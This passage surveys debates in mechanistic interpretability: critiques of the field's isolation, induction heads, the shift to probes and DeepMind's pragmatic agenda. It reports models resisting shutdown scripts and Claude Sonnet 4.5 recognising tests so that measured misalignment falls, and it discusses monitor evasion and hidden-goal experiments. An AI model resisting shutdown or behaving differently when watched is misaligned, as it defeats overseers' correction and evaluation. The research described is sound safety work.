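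The criticism continued on the forums, where a later commenter asked why histories of mechanistic interpretability left out nearly all explainability research by people outside the rationalist scene, the online community around LessWrong. The commenter found the failures of SAEs unsurprising and thought the field should discuss why it had taken so long to notice them. One suggested reading was a 2017 neuroscience paper that applied standard methods of brain research to a microprocessor to see whether they would reveal how it works. Mechanistic interpretability researchers might be expected to know the paper, since their community had compared its own work to neuroscience.

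### The case for starting afresh

Readers disagreed about Casper's post. One praised his careful citations and saw the same isolation in alignment research on learning human values. Another, who had just begun reading about explainable AI, found the timing helpful. A third thought it "far too strong" to describe the resemblance to program synthesis as reinvention. A fourth downvoted the post because they thought reinventing and reframing ideas can be valuable, but agreed that interpretability researchers had too little incentive to produce useful results.

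A commenter saw nothing necessarily wrong with two groups working on the same idea under different names. Casper replied that the difference in terminology had confused and limited him personally. He added that the disentanglement literature had produced useful methods for training more interpretable networks, while the safety community had not. The commenter answered that different groups often study the same topic in different terms, which is normal and may help a field, and that this is wasteful only when isolation leads one group to repeat another's work or confuses people. The commenter argued that Casper should establish waste by showing that someone had already done the same work or by giving a real example of needless confusion.

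Research on superposition does not clearly repeat research on disentanglement, because the technical claims differ. Casper's point about terminology still matters, because a newcomer who searches only for "superposition" will miss methods published under "disentanglement".

Olah's remarks on "research debt" are relevant to both positions. He compares learning a field to climbing a mountain, which poor explanations, bad notation and half-digested ideas make higher than necessary. A new term can make a field easier to learn if it clarifies a distinction, as "superposition" does in the example with three features. But if the old term stays in use, readers have to learn both and work out how they are related.

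Olah also makes a case for outsiders. He compares research ideas to investments and says he tries to "beat the market" by working on things other people undervalue. People may be able to do this because they care about something others don't, such as AI safety, or because they have an insight few others share. His own bet was that anyone willing to put in enough effort could understand neural networks.

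Nanda claimed in his 2022 guide that mechanistic interpretability differed from other interpretability research in its culture, its taste in results and the kinds of evidence people cared about. He thought its researchers more often studied one model on one task in detail. He called the boundary fuzzy, told readers to take his account "with a pinch of salt" because he was biased, and acknowledged the older field by linking to a review of research on BERT. Andreas, who works in NLP, later guessed that the difference was mainly in the authors' social networks. The two accounts are compatible, since people who talk mostly to one another tend to develop the same taste.

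Researchers from both communities later collaborated on the January 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues, whose many co-authors included Casper, Nanda and Atticus Geiger.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are a good test of whether the newcomers' taste helped them find something the established field had missed. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in small models in 2021. A year later, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic made them famous with a study of many models that linked them to in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from a prompt.

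Given the text "Tamsin Okafor sat down. Tamsin", with each word treated as one token, a model that has never seen the name can still predict "Okafor" next. An early head stores at "Okafor" the information that the previous word was "Tamsin", and a later head uses this to find "Okafor" and make it more probable.

The algebra shows why the later head depends on the earlier one. An attention head compares a query from the current position i with a key from each earlier position j. Normally the key describes xⱼ, the word at j, but the early head has added information about the previous word, xⱼ₋₁. If the later head reads only this added information, its score is roughly

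score(i, j) = query(xᵢ) · key(xⱼ₋₁)

The score is high when the word before position j matches the current word. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With ten positions, a score of 5 at "Okafor" and 0 elsewhere would put e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or 94%, of the attention on "Okafor". Without the early head, nothing at "Okafor" would mark it as the word after "Tamsin".

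NLP researchers already knew part of this. In 2019 Olga Kovaleva and colleagues sorted BERT's attention heads by their attention patterns, one of which was attention to neighbouring words. Such studies described heads one at a time. They could also have revealed a head that attends to the word after an earlier copy of the current word, but its attention pattern alone would not explain how it finds that word. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are generally sceptical of claims to novelty, credit the work on induction heads with moving from individual heads to interactions between pairs, and say that it excited NLP researchers.

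Olsson and colleagues also followed models through training and found that induction heads appeared suddenly, at about the time the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers had strong causal evidence that the heads were responsible for most of this improvement in small models without MLPs, but their evidence for larger models with MLPs was mainly correlational.

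Researchers still dispute how much induction heads explain. Nanda's guide classes them as a circuit running from the model's input to its output, while Saphra and Wiegreffe consider them only one part of such a circuit.

This discovery counts in favour of newcomers with unusual aims. The researchers wanted a complete account of a computation, so they began with models that most people in NLP would have found too simple to be interesting. The discovery also supports a commenter's point to Casper that toy problems in science have often led to theories that help with real ones. Casper did not object in principle, but he thought toy work should eventually lead to competitive tools, and he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of circuits research.

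This example is poor evidence for reading less, though. Elhage and colleagues knew the research on attention heads and said their work followed its lead. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduces Nanda, one of their co-authors, as a Cambridge graduate who did several research internships before joining Anthropic. He was new to the field, but he joined a team that included Olah, who had studied the insides of networks for years. The example shows what people can achieve with a different goal and experienced colleagues. An example that isolates the effect of not reading would be hard to find.

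### The turn to simpler methods

In *Mechanistic Interpretability* (July 2024), Nanda still described the field's core hypothesis as being that models learn algorithms people can understand, and its job as reverse-engineering them. A year later he told 80,000 Hours that he had gone "from idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism".

Olah's work on image models first persuaded Neel Nanda that researchers might understand networks almost completely. Nanda grew more hopeful when he worked out, from the weights of a small model, that it used Fourier transforms to do modular addition (the kind used on a clock face). But language models proved too messy to understand that thoroughly. He no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model is not deceptive, and doubts that any other method will. He used to see a low chance that the field would be an "incredibly big deal", and now sees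 a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal".

He also called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and much older than mechanistic interpretability. Part of their appeal is that a linear probe adds very little computation, and a company that monitors every conversation cannot afford a tool that doubles the cost of running its model. Probes had also outperformed SAEs in his team's tests.

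This conversion is consistent with the NLP critics' objection that a probe can find information the model does not use. That objection matters much less for detecting harmful requests than for explaining a model's answer, because a probe can detect such requests whether or not the model acts on the information. However, Nanda points out that people have had little opportunity to try to defeat monitors based on probes, so nobody knows how well they would withstand such attempts.

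His team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind published in December 2025. The team had been disappointed by progress towards full reverse engineering, including its own, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools. It now wants each project to serve a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and wants researchers to measure progress on a "proxy task" that they can test today. For example, a team that wants to uncover hidden goals in future models can train a current model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues to find it.

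The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering, probes and the model's written reasoning before anything more elaborate. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown. Once they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They stopped there, without looking at its activations. (Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally still resisted under the clearer instruction.)

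Casper argued in 2023 that researchers should not favour a difficult or interesting method over an easy one. He also listed practical results from outside mechanistic interpretability and asked readers how excited they would be if circuit researchers had achieved them. The DeepMind team named him among the people who had made its points earlier, along with Been Kim, who leads another interpretability team at DeepMind, and Chris Potts, an NLP researcher at Stanford. This acknowledgement is better evidence that Casper made the points first than a complaint from him would be, because the team gave up some credit by making it. It does not show how much each person influenced the team's decision.

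Hindsight is a bigger problem in the team's account of its work on SAEs. The researchers say they spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, and that they would have learned faster from practical tasks. But they wrote this after SAEs had done badly on such tasks. If SAEs had done well, the same work might look like necessary preparation. Nanda's 2024 talk does at least confirm that he held the earlier view at the time.

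### Defenders of full reverse engineering

One of Google DeepMind's main examples shows the value of both simple methods and curiosity. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model recognised the tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind also reports that the project began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Lindsey finds practical tasks useful for checking a final result but is wary of relying on them during the research.

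Other critics thought the new approach would discourage important discoveries. One commenter on the announcement argued that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. The DeepMind team accepts that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected research, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team thinks the field already does plenty, because researchers enjoy it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to using interpretability tools while judging success by a chosen practical measure.

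The fullest defence, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, came within days from a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity. It compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger can show at once that the programmer's assumptions were wrong. The author also expects future AI to be very different from current models, so a method that works for reasons nobody understands might stop working without warning.

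The post cites progress on circuits as evidence. The GPT-2 circuit for choosing names had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. The author's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained those models from scratch to have few connections, so the result does not show that the same behaviours have equally simple explanations in ordinary models. The author also admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, which leaves plenty of room for measurable progress but also shows how far away the goal is.

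In the replies, one critic argued that a person cannot hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question confidently requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. A supporter of ambitious research pointed to a different weakness of the pragmatic approach, arguing that if developers use a signal from inside a model to decide how to change it, the changes may only hide the signal, while a deeper understanding might let them fix the cause.

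The division over ambition does not follow the old boundary between the communities. Potts, whose pragmatic arguments the DeepMind team had acknowledged, defends ambitious research in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and says AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists. Nanda also compares his field to biology, but draws the more modest lesson that biologists have learned many useful things without fully understanding any organism.
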